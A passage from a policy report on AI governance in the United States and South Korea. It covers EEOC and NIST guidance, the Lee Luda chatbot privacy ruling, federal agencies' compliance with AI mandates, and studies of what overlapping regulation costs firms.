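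The Labor Department's row is the only one where the underlying law ended along with the guidance. Federal contractors' general duties on race and sex came from an executive order, not a statute, so a president could end them without Congress. The statutes the EEOC enforces are much harder to remove. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a woman rejected for a job can still file a charge with the EEOC and then sue on her own. In 2025 a federal court in California let older applicants pursue a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, which makes hiring software. The EEOC had supported the case in 2024, but the applicants did not need its help to continue.

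She cannot rely on the lawyers of the EEOC, which filed only about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in fiscal year 2026, according to the law firm Littler (2026). Littler describes a general trend towards fewer lawsuits.

The EEOC may withdraw the four-fifths rule next. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the White House a plan to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid discriminating by accident. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule. The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted them together in 1978, after several years of using two competing sets. If the EEOC rescinds them, employers will lose the best American example of agencies merging their guidance on hiring, and courts will still have to decide when a gap in selection rates, such as 60 to 42,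 is too wide.

### Sector agencies or one federal framework

Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it wrote its AI guides, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* for applying existing laws. The Civil Rights Act is older than automated résumé scoring, but its test for any screening device, whether the device measures what the job requires, needs no updating. Until Congress passes better laws, existing ones are among the few ways to hold anyone responsible. ITIF's point about expertise in South Korea also applies here, because an employment regulator is better placed than a general AI office to judge what a warehouse job requires.

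Critics can reply that old laws leave odd gaps. The FCC cannot label an advertisement on a streaming service, and the FEC's ban does not clearly reach deepfakes by independent groups. Under case-by-case enforcement, a firm also learns what it did wrong only after somebody has sued. The events of 2025 suggest that an agency can also lose interest in a subject within a week. A national AI office under the same president would have been just as exposed to such a change, because the weakness lies in relying on guidance, whoever writes it.

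In a 2023 letter, Lucas and Comer argued for a single framework. They said that Congress had asked for one government-wide document, that NIST had consulted widely on it, and that a second document, the White House's Blueprint, made it harder for firms to know which definition to use. A shared framework lets a company classify its products once instead of several times. NIST's framework has also outlasted a change of president, unlike the Blueprint.

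The NIST framework's generality helped it survive, but it is also the main argument against relying on it. NIST tells the warehouse to measure bias but not how much bias is unlawful. The warehouse has to find that limit in employment law, and a lender has to find a different one in credit law. A single document is also easier to target politically than guidance spread across several agencies, as the White House showed when it told NIST which subjects to remove.

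The two sides are partly talking about different things. Definitions and testing methods are much the same for a bank and a warehouse, so NIST could supply them for everyone. Acceptable results differ by sector, so each sector's regulator has to decide them. The Blueprint dispute was about definitions, so one document would have been better than two. The joint statement was about legal duties, so the four agencies had good reason to be involved, but they would have helped firms more with a common test for bias.

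Recent proposals differ on how to divide this work among agencies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has worked with the administration on a federal framework, favours a sectoral approach in which oversight depends on the risk and setting of each use, according to MeriTalk's *House GOP Leaders Seek GAO Review of AI Laws Nationwide*. That would leave hiring with the EEOC and lending with the financial regulators. An executive order of December 2025, aimed mainly at state AI laws, instead told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, a much wider task than labelling political advertisements. In 2024 Carr, who now leads the FCC, accused it of an "utter lack of institutional expertise" on labelling those advertisements.

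General-purpose models are the hardest to fit into a sectoral system because they do not yet belong to any sector before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. No employment or credit regulator could do that work. The natural candidate is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025. Roll Call reported that Obernolte plans a bill to write the centre into law. Later presidents could not then abolish it without Congress, though they could still tell it what to look for.

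## When guidance is followed and when it is ignored

Nobody has to follow guidance, so people who do usually have some other reason. A regulator may be able to enforce an older law against the same conduct. A legislature may copy the text into a statute, a customer may write it into a contract, or a company may make it a rule for its own staff. Each of these has led people to follow guidance in South Korea or the United States, but none does so reliably.

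### The Lee Luda chatbot

In December 2020 a Korean start-up, ScatterLab, released a chatbot called Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. As Park and colleagues explain, ScatterLab had trained a model to interpret what a user wrote and then pick a reply from a database of about 100 million real messages by women in their twenties, rather than compose one.

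Users soon complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and some replies revealed personal details. ScatterLab suspended the service and later scrapped the model.

South Korea's privacy authority, PIPC, opened an investigation on 12 January 2021 and ruled on 28 April. It found that ScatterLab had used two of its earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, to collect the messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The company had trained the chatbot on 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses.

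ScatterLab's terms mentioned "new service development", and users accepted them by logging in. PIPC decided that nobody could have guessed from those words that private conversations would end up in a chatbot, and that the company had therefore used the data beyond its original purpose for collecting it. Civic groups also objected to the login screen, arguing that the law requires separate consent for each item, The Asia Business Daily reported.

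Since 2020, Korean law had also let companies use personal data for scientific research without consent if they pseudonymised it, meaning they disguised people's identities. PIPC ruled that this exception did not cover Lee Luda because ScatterLab had done too little to disguise identities and because sending people's whole sentences to strangers was not research. The company had also posted 1,431 messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations on the code-sharing site GitHub.

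PIPC found eight violations. It issued corrective orders, a fine of 55.5 million won and a further penalty of 47.8 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The fine and penalty together came to about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages ScatterLab had used. Users also sued, and a Seoul court issued a judgment on 12 June 2025, more than four years after the chatbot's release. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

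Park and colleagues call this the first case in which Korean authorities treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law. PIPC could act because the privacy statute set a specific duty to obtain consent for a stated purpose and let the commission punish breaches, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot was ethical. The PACT principles of 2018 and the communications regulator's principles of 2019 were available while ScatterLab was building the chatbot, but the company could disregard both without penalty.

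However, the case is a poor test of the government's 2020 AI Ethics Standards. They became final on 23 December 2020, the month the chatbot launched, and ScatterLab had been using the messages since February. The case therefore doesn't show whether the standards would have changed the design if they had come out a year earlier.

Privacy law also did not address the chatbot's hateful replies, since the reported violations all concern how ScatterLab handled data. If the company had obtained proper consent and removed the names, the chatbot could have insulted the same people without breaking the rules that PIPC enforced. The 2020 standards, which required minimising discrimination, did cover the insults, but no one could enforce them. The chatbot went offline because of public anger, not because of the law or the standards.

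ScatterLab published its own ethics principles in early 2022 and added a filter for abusive language. The company reported that a test version was 99.78 percent non-toxic on average. If that is a share of replies, about one in 450 was toxic. The new chatbot, which generates its own sentences, came out that October.

Enforcing an existing law works only where the law covers the harm and an agency is willing to act. Since the changes of 2025, American job applicants and borrowers can no longer count on an agency to do so.

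### Copying guidance into statute

South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter began with a stronger legal basis than most guidance. The government drafted it in 2007 under Article 18 of a new act to promote intelligent robots, which provided a mandate for such a charter. It hoped that an ethical foundation would help the robot industry grow. Hardly anyone discussed the draft for the next ten years. In 2018, when the act was due to expire, some scholars published a revised version and tried to win support for it. The act was extended by ten years, until June 2028, but in 2024 Park and colleagues found that the charter was still a draft and that the government had no formal plan to adopt it.

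The PACT principles of 2018 had no legal mandate but, unlike the charter, became part of Article 62 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation. The charter's legal mandate was evidently not enough to secure the same result.

Park and colleagues suggest that the charter failed partly because few Koreans dealt with robots in daily life. Most of the country's robots were in factories, and even in 2022 industrial robots made up about three quarters of robot sales by value. Interest in AI, by contrast, soared in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. PACT's drafters were also carrying out the ministries' December 2016 plan, which called for a legislative framework as well as an ethical one, so officials had a reason to take the principles further. Both explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to distinguish between them.

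PACT also had limited success because the act's duties on AI are mostly general. It is hard to say what a company would have to do to breach "publicness", and even harder to see how a regulator could prove a breach in court.

Agencies can ignore even specifically worded guidance. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) notes that a December 2020 executive order told American agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, and that Congress wrote this duty into the Advancing American AI Act two years later. A missing inventory is easy to spot, yet the Small Business Administration published none for 2021 to 2024. Its first came out in March 2026 and listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. GAO, the congressional auditor, can expose such a lapse and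 recommend a remedy, but it cannot fine an agency.

### Contracts and checklists

A government that buys software can require sellers to follow its guidance. A company that would otherwise ignore a guideline on testing for bias may follow it to win a contract, and may then sell the same tested product to other customers.

An agency can follow guidance on buying AI only if it knows that it is buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies. In some cases the agency sought AI, but in others the supplier introduced it where the agency had set no AI requirements. For example, an agency might renew its personnel software and find that the new version ranks job applicants. The contract would probably contain no conditions on AI, because nobody had expected to need them. GAO chose the four agencies partly because their AI purchasing was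 mature, so less experienced agencies may do worse.

People can complete a checklist without doing the work behind it. In 2020, OMB, the president's budget office, gave agencies a template for describing their powers to regulate AI and any rules they planned. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section, while the health department listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho think the difference probably arose because the health department was already working hard on an AI strategy.

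An accurate form can also omit what readers most want to know. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The article adds that the inventory gives little detail on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform.

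### Whether agencies follow their own government's instructions

Government agencies are easier to study than firms because they have to publish much of what they do. Most of the AI instructions they receive are binding, so one would expect agencies to follow them more often than firms follow voluntary advice.

Lawrence and colleagues checked 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Using public documents in October and November 2022, they confirmed that agencies had carried out about 27 percent of the requirements and missed another 16 percent. They could not confirm the remaining 58 percent either way. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued its memorandum on regulating private AI about 16 months after its deadline.

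That memorandum asked each agency with regulatory powers to publish a plan that listed its legal authority over AI. Together, the plans would have shown where agencies' powers overlapped. Lawrence and colleagues identified 41 agencies that probably had to publish one, and found plans from five.

The inventories of AI uses were somewhat more common. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76 percent had published no inventory, though some may have had no AI to report. But even among the 49 that an earlier study had found using AI, 47 percent had published none. Some inventories had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system for travellers, although the agency had a public website about the system.

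These figures may understate what agencies did, since some work was not public. The count also treats trivial and important requirements alike, and too few similar studies of other subjects exist to show whether compliance with AI requirements was unusual. Several agencies published inventories after the researchers released their first results in December 2022, which suggests that publicizing noncompliance has some effect.

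GAO has examined many of the same issues in a series of audits, most of them titled *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had inventories, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, but only five gave complete information on every use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations GAO made in 2023.

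Agencies complied much better with some newer instructions. In September 2024, GAO found that agencies had fully met all 13 requirements it selected from President Biden's AI order, each due that March. A month later, Wang and colleagues looked for agencies' required plans for following OMB's 2024 rules on using AI.

| Check | What agencies had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, late 2022 | Publish a plan on regulating AI | 5 of 41 agencies (12%) |
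| Lawrence and colleagues, late 2022 | Publish an inventory, if known to use AI | 26 of 49 agencies and sub-agencies (53%) |
| GAO, December 2023 | Meet all the AI requirements specific to the agency | 10 of 23 agencies, with one exempt |
| GAO, September 2024 | Meet selected requirements due in March 2024 | 13 of 13 requirements |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2024 | Publish a plan for following OMB's rules, or declare that they use no AI | 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) |
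| GAO, July 2025 | Carry out GAO's 2023 recommendations | 4 of 35 recommendations (11%) |

The 12 percent figure and the later 86 percent figure concern different plans and different groups of agencies, so they are not directly comparable. Including smaller agencies and counting each sub-agency as part of its parent lowers the later figure to 64 percent.

Clearer instructions probably explain part of the improvement. In 2022 no one had published a list of the agencies required to produce a plan on regulating AI, and the researchers asked for one without success. GAO later confirmed that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them the requirement covered. Some of the 36 agencies without a plan may not have known they needed one. For the 2024 plans, agencies had a template and a fixed deadline, and most large agencies had a named official in charge. Wang and colleagues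 also credit stronger leadership from the White House.

An agency can publish a plan without following it. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans in 2024, 25 reported having internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked in practice.

The latest test of whether agencies follow guidance came on 3 April 2026, when they had to stop using any high-impact AI system that lacked the minimum safeguards OMB required, such as testing before use. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements, while a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Others had reclassified some of their systems.

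Reclassification is legitimate if a system was never high-impact, but it also lets an agency meet the deadline without testing the system. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Those 110 are about one in five of the 555 systems, but the count does not show how many of the decisions were right.

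Two audits from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the problem persists in large agencies. The tax service uses AI in hundreds of ways and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. At the Defense Department, GAO auditors asked ten components about one AI project each. Four answered that none of their project's requirements matched the department's own principles of Responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had 378 AI uses in February 2026, so these ten selected cases cannot show how common the problem is across all of them. GAO blamed problems with collaboration and staffing and recommended, among other things, that the forum for settling such issues decide how often to meet.

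Lawrence and colleagues likewise mainly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, and say vague instructions made matters worse. They found less reason to suspect deliberate resistance, but they do not rule out other motives. For example, officials may have doubted that the executive order on inventories would survive, because it was issued in the last weeks of a presidency.

### What company codes can prove

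Several of South Korea's largest technology companies have adopted their own AI principles. Kakao published the first in January 2018, followed by Samsung Electronics in 2019, Naver in February 2021, SK Telecom in May 2021 and LG in August 2022. SK Telecom turned its seven values into a checklist for every stage of a product's life, and LG set up a task force to train staff and look for ethical problems during research.

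The resemblance between these codes and official guidance does not prove that the government influenced the companies, since the communications regulator also borrowed from companies and both sides could have drawn on the same international principles. Samsung's and Kakao's first codes cannot have come from the government's standards, because they predate the completion of those standards in December 2020.

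The later dates don't show that companies followed the government's standards either. Naver's principles appeared two months after the standards, but also one month after PIPC began investigating Lee Luda. A company that wanted to avoid ScatterLab's troubles had good reason to publish principles whether or not it had read the government's. Naver also wrote its principles with a research group at Seoul National University, which could have contributed ideas from elsewhere.

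Stronger evidence would be an unusual detail that a company copied from an official guide into its own code, or an early draft that the company changed after the guide came out. Researchers could also compare firms that a guide addressed with similar firms that it did not. Government influence is still likely, even though comparing two lists of principles cannot measure it. Park and colleagues report that officials use incentives, administrative guidance and direct talks to steer industry even when the official policy is self-regulation.

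A company could copy the government's code word for word, but this would have little effect if its engineers made the same decisions as before.

### An experiment with software engineers

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, changes what engineers say they would do. The code covers software in general.

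The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40. They all imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then faced the same 11 dilemmas, about issues such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

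The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to emit less pollution when they detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43 percent) would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38 percent).

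This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With groups of about 50, the result for the Volkswagen dilemma is consistent with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Both groups also read that their employer cared about ethics, so McNamara and colleagues were testing what a detailed code adds to a general appeal, which is less than it adds when there is no appeal. They measured intentions, not behaviour, and their participants had no manager who might enforce the code. In several similar experiments in other professions, people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while other experiments found no effect.

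The news may have influenced students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that showing engineers real cases could work better than showing them rules. But they did not randomize which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, Korean engineers may have learned more from the Lee Luda fine than from the ethics standards of the same winter.

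### Whether several documents are ignored more than one

A guide can lose readers when other agencies publish on the same subject, but the number of firms that take some official advice may still rise. Suppose a firm has a 40 percent chance of using any given guide on hiring tools. If three agencies publish guides and the chances are independent, 78 percent of firms will use at least one guide, though only 6 percent will use all three. If firms instead have time for only one guide, and 40 percent still use one, each guide will reach about 13 percent of firms on average. An agency that surveyed its own readers would then see a steep decline, even though as many firms were taking advice as before.

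Publishing three guides instead of one could reduce how much guidance companies follow overall. A small company that finds three different definitions of fairness may give up on all of them. But if the three agencies give the same advice, they may persuade a company that one agency could not.

None of the audits or experiments described here compares the effect of one guidance document with that of several. The closest theory, which Lawrence and colleagues cite to explain their results, is that an agency with many tasks and many overseers will neglect the duties that nobody enforces. If so, each additional voluntary guide would probably be followed less than the last. But other explanations would also fit their data, and they studied government agencies, not firms.

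The federal record counts against the simplest version of the idea that people comply less as instructions pile up. President Biden's 2023 order alone contained more than 100 requirements, yet large agencies complied better in 2024 than agencies had in 2022. The White House was also paying more attention by then, which could have hidden any harm from the larger number of requirements. Japan's merger of its guidelines would have been a good natural experiment, but the ministry's first survey on the merged text came six months after the merger, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with.

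A version of McNamara's experiment could test how overlapping guidance affects developers' decisions. Researchers would give some developers one guide on hiring tools, others three guides that agree, and others three that differ, then ask them all to decide how to test the same tool. Each group would need about 360 developers, far more people than McNamara and colleagues had, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 percent in the share who make a bad decision.

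## What overlapping regulation costs firms

Businesses often complain about having to follow several agencies' documents on one subject, but the best measurements of what overlap costs come from binding American regulation. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) conclude that having several federal agencies deal with the same subjects raises listed companies' costs and lowers their productivity, profits and growth.

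### Measuring fragmentation with words

The data come from the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, in which agencies publish final rules, draft rules, and notices, including those about hearings and enforcement orders. A working paper version by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) describes the method in full. They collected more than 780,000 documents from 1994 to 2019 and used a computer program to group words that tend to appear together into 100 topics, a number they chose. "Habitat" and "species" fall into one topic, for example, and "hospital" and "payment" into another. The program also estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic, so a rule on lending to farmers might be 70 percent banking and 30 percent agriculture.

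They then calculated each agency's share of the words on each topic in a given year. A topic's fragmentation is 1 minus the sum of those squared shares, which is the chance that two words picked at random from the topic come from different agencies. It is 0 if one agency wrote everything, and 0.992 if all 121 agencies in the data wrote equal amounts. Fragmentation is 0.34 for rules on investment companies and 0.95 for freedom of information.

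Finally, they ran the same program on each company's annual report to find out which topics matter to it. The company's score is the average of the topics' scores, weighted by the space each topic takes up in the report:

Firm's fragmentation = Σᵢ Pᵢ × (1 − Σₐ ωᵢₐ²)

Pᵢ is the share of the report that concerns topic i, and ωᵢₐ is agency a's share of the Federal Register's words on that topic.

Suppose an American company that makes hiring software writes about only two topics, and only the EEOC and the FTC publish anything on them.

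| Topic | EEOC's words | FTC's words | Topic's fragmentation | Share of the company's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | 500 | 500 | 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50 | 75% |
| Data privacy | 100 | 900 | 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18 | 25% |

The company's score is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.42. If the FTC stopped writing about discrimination, that topic would score 0 and the company's score would drop to 0.045. But the score would also drop, to 0.26, if the company gave a quarter of its next report to discrimination and the rest to privacy, even if neither agency did anything.

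A high score does not always mean anyone has to do the same work twice. Freedom of information probably scores so high because almost every agency has its own rules for answering requests for its records. A company that wants records from one agency can ignore the other agencies' rules. The score therefore measures fragmentation broadly, and only some of it is overlap.

### What happened to the companies

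The data contain 60,573 annual observations of companies from 1995 to 2019. Most scores are close to the average of about 0.81. The hospital company HCA is near the bottom at 0.73. Some small banks are near the top at 0.87 because they write about few topics but several agencies regulate them.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues report their results for a rise of one standard deviation, about 0.027, which is roughly a fifth of the gap between HCA and the highest-scoring bank. The table converts some of their estimates into more familiar units.

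| Outcome in the following year | Change when fragmentation rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Overheads (selling, general and administrative expenses) | Up by $1.00 to $1.30 per $100 of assets, from an average of about $27 |
| Productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) | Down by 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down by about 1 percentage point |
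| Sales growth | Down by about 4 percentage points, from an average of about 11% |
| Growth in assets | Down by 5 to 6 percentage points |
| New rivals joining the stock market | 0.67 fewer |
| Total number of listed rivals | About 6 fewer; the median company has 26 |

For a company with $100 million in assets, the extra overheads would be at least $1 million a year. The productivity result is less certain than the others because, in the strictest comparison, an estimate that far from zero would occur about one time in eleven even if fragmentation had no effect.

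The companies also hired slightly more people for their size, though only in the strictest comparison. They may have needed extra staff to deal with regulators. The total word count of regulations had no clear relation to overheads or productivity, but a higher count was associated with slower growth.

When a company's regulatory fragmentation rose, more of its rivals also left its line of business. In the working paper, these rivals moved into another business and remained publicly traded. The published article adds that small firms became more likely to leave an industry. This fits the idea that learning what each agency requires costs about the same for large and small companies, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. Large incumbents could gain from fragmentation if it keeps competitors away.

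### Duplication or inconsistency

Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute the damage partly to duplication but more to inconsistency between agencies. They give the example of two agencies that both want pollution figures, one in metric units and the other in imperial.

Nobody could read hundreds of thousands of documents to look for contradictions, so the researchers used joint authorship as a sign of consistency. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other in it. If inconsistency is expensive, fragmentation should harm companies less when their reports mostly concern topics on which agencies usually write jointly.

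The estimated effect on overheads is 0.432 for these companies, about a fifth smaller than the 0.545 for other companies. The effect on return on assets is about half as large, and the effect on asset growth is a third smaller. The difference for sales growth could easily be chance, and the effect on productivity is slightly larger for these companies. The evidence that coordination helps is fairly good but not consistent across measures.

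The smaller effects for companies on jointly regulated topics are weaker evidence that inconsistency costs more than duplication. A joint document also removes some duplication, because the company has one text to read and perhaps one form to fill in, so the smaller effects could come from either saving. Four fifths of the effect on overheads remains for these companies, so contradictions between separate documents may not be the main expense.

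The distinction may not matter much to governments, because writing guidance jointly is a remedy for both problems. Japan's two ministries wrote their business guidelines together. But agencies can sign a joint document without settling anything. The four American agencies that signed the 2023 joint statement on automated systems would count as co-authors by this test, although they left employers and lenders with the same separate guidance as before.

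### Whether fragmentation caused the losses

Companies with high fragmentation scores might do badly for other reasons, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years and with others in its industry in the same year. They accounted for size, the number of business lines, the range of topics in the annual report and the amount of regulation, and measured fragmentation a year before the outcomes. These steps rule out many simple explanations, such as banks having both many regulators and slow growth.

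In a 2026 summary of the published study, Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe two further checks. They randomly matched companies' topics with Federal Register topics 1,000 times to see whether meaningless scores would produce similar results. They also used a standard method to judge how much their estimates would change if they had left out an important factor.

The score may mislead because it depends partly on what the company chooses to write. Three of the 16 most fragmented topics concern penalties in banking, tax and securities. A company under investigation will probably write more about penalties, which raises its score, and may then spend more on lawyers and grow more slowly. The investigation would have caused all of this, without any change in how agencies divide their work. The researchers controlled for cash flow and market value, but those may not reveal trouble early enough.

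They also repeated the analysis without companies whose assets had changed by more than 20 percent in a year. The effect on sales growth was still clear but fell by 44 percent, so those companies account for a good part of the original estimate. A stricter test would fix each company's mix of topics at its first year, so that its score could change only when the agencies acted.

The estimates are also a poor guide to what a government-wide reform would achieve, because they compare companies within the same year and cannot show what happens when fragmentation falls for everyone. According to LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers* (2023), the average company's fragmentation fell from about 0.85 to 0.75 over the period. For a fall of that size, the sales estimate implies about 15 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than the average company's entire growth rate.

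The best evidence on causes would come from a sudden reorganisation of who regulates what. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for one but found none that was large enough and affected enough companies. League and Shi (2025), in *Administrative Fragmentation in Health Care*, had a better opportunity. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, had merged its billing arrangements for different kinds of care in stages, so they could compare hospitals that the change reached early with those it reached later.

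The Becker Friedman Institute reports that after the billing bodies for one insurance programme merged, the share of patients whose care involved several administrative bodies fell by more than 35 percentage points. Insurers' refusals to pay for doctors' services after a hospital stay fell by only 2.3 percent, and hospitals' administrative costs did not change. These results are a serious reason not to expect savings from mergers. However, bodies running the same programme had probably disagreed less than separate regulators do, so merging them may have removed a division that was causing little trouble.

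### Takeovers and networks of agencies

Regulatory fragmentation may also make companies less attractive to buyers. *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* (Hasan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a company was about 21.7 percent less likely to become a takeover target when its fragmentation rose by one standard deviation. A 5 percent chance, for example, would fall to about 4 percent.

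They give two explanations on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. Buyers find these companies hard to value because their profits are more volatile and analysts disagree more about their prospects. The companies also have higher overheads and slower asset growth, which is consistent with Kalmenovitz and colleagues' findings. The stock market reacted better to the takeovers that did go ahead, perhaps because only buyers with strong reasons completed them. That makes the total loss smaller than the number of missing deals suggests.

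Hasan and colleagues used the 2016 election to test whether fragmented regulation deters takeovers. President Trump had promised less red tape, and average fragmentation fell sharply after he took office. Companies whose regulation had been highly fragmented then became more likely to attract buyers, relative to others. But banks have some of the most fragmented regulation, and they also benefited from lower corporate taxes and looser banking rules in 2017 and 2018, either of which could have encouraged takeovers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that fragmentation rose in some fields after the election, including energy conservation and endangered species.

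Heavy regulation does not always discourage mergers. Fich, Griffin and Kalmenovitz, who studied the amount of regulation rather than its division among agencies, found that highly regulated companies made more bids for other companies and that their exposure to regulation fell considerably after the mergers. Heavily regulated companies could be keen buyers even if companies with many regulators are unattractive purchases.

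In a network study, Straughter and Carley mapped which of 453 federal bodies had issued final regulations together between 1993 and 2019. About half had never done so. Most joint regulations came from a department and one of its own agencies, so even a jointly issued document may involve little coordination between separate regulators.

The study also found that agencies with more partners imposed less "regulatory burden", but this follows partly from how it defined burden, which was the number of keywords an agency shares with others multiplied by the proportion of its regulations that it issues alone. An agency with 1,000 shared keywords that issues 80 percent of its regulations alone would score 800. If it issued half of them jointly, its score would fall to 500, even if companies had as much work as before. The study is therefore good evidence of how seldom agencies write regulations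 together, but it provides little evidence of what companies would save if agencies did so more often.

### From American rules to AI guidance

The Kalmenovitz data end in 2019, before almost all the agency guidance on AI came out. The data include some guidance, because agencies publish certain policy statements and interpretations alongside their final rules. But the data leave out advice published only on an agency's website, such as the EEOC's guides to AI in hiring.

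Voluntary guidance should usually cost companies less than binding rules do, though the gap is probably smaller where the guidance explains a law. But the effect on small firms could be larger than the American estimates, because the sample contains only companies that file annual reports with the SEC. A start-up like ScatterLab, which made the Lee Luda chatbot, would not be in it.

When guidance is inconsistent, the work of reconciling it can grow faster than the number of documents. A company reading three guides has three pairs to compare, but a company reading eight, one from each of the South Korean bodies that published between 2018 and 2025, has 28 (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If the guides agree, it can skim most of the comparisons. A language model may reduce this work, since it can compare eight documents in minutes and draft the same answer for several forms. It helps less when two agencies ask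 for different things and a manager has to decide which one to follow.

None of these studies measures what the public gets in return. Several agencies may catch hazards that one would miss, and some of what companies lose can benefit others. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) links fragmentation to higher effective tax rates, apparently because oversight by other agencies makes it harder for companies to avoid taxes. In the Kalmenovitz study, the extra tax would appear as lower profit. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that companies with more fragmented regulation spent less on lobbying, probably because they were less sure whom to lobby. Less lobbying may well be good for the public, even if companies lose influence.

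According to the 2026 summary, federal employees were more likely to be promoted when their agency was more active, particularly if it moved into subjects outside its core expertise. This supports the suspicion that some agencies write about a new subject to expand their remit. AI is an obvious subject for an ambitious official to choose, but the data end too early to show whether any did.

### Direct estimates for AI

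The cost of overlap is the difference between what companies spend following several documents and what they would spend following one document that contained the same guidance. Suppose one agency's guide takes 100 hours to follow and another's takes 80, but a merged guide would take 120. The overlap then adds 60 hours of work. A full estimate for AI would repeat this calculation for many companies.

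Published estimates usually cover single rules or laws, not the overlap between them. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* looks at a proposed federal rule that would have made AI developers report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The official estimate was 333 hours. AEI asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work, and got 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Estimates for one rule can differ by a factor of four, so an estimate of the overlap between two rules would be very uncertain.

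Business groups have tended to focus on state laws. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues against a patchwork of state rules and, in support, describes an analysis of what comprehensive AI regulation would cost nationwide. The Chamber has also objected to duplicative federal rules, which it blamed in a 2025 letter for bottlenecks in adopting AI.

The closest count of overlap comes from cybersecurity. *Trump AI Reg Plan Can Work Now on Cybersecurity*, by the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, classes 232 of 304 federal regulations (76 percent) as "functionally duplicative" across two or more agencies. The group has an interest in a high figure. Its method, which uses AI tools to group texts with similar meanings, may also overstate duplication, because two agencies can write similar rules for different companies. For example, a bank and a pipeline operator might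 each have to write one security plan, each for a different agency.

### The British experiment with joint advice

Four British regulators tried to save companies the work of reconciling their advice. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (which handles privacy), Ofcom (communications) and the Financial Conduct Authority cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They ran an AI and Digital Hub for a year from April 2024. A company with an innovative product that concerned at least two of the regulators could submit questions and receive one free, informal answer.

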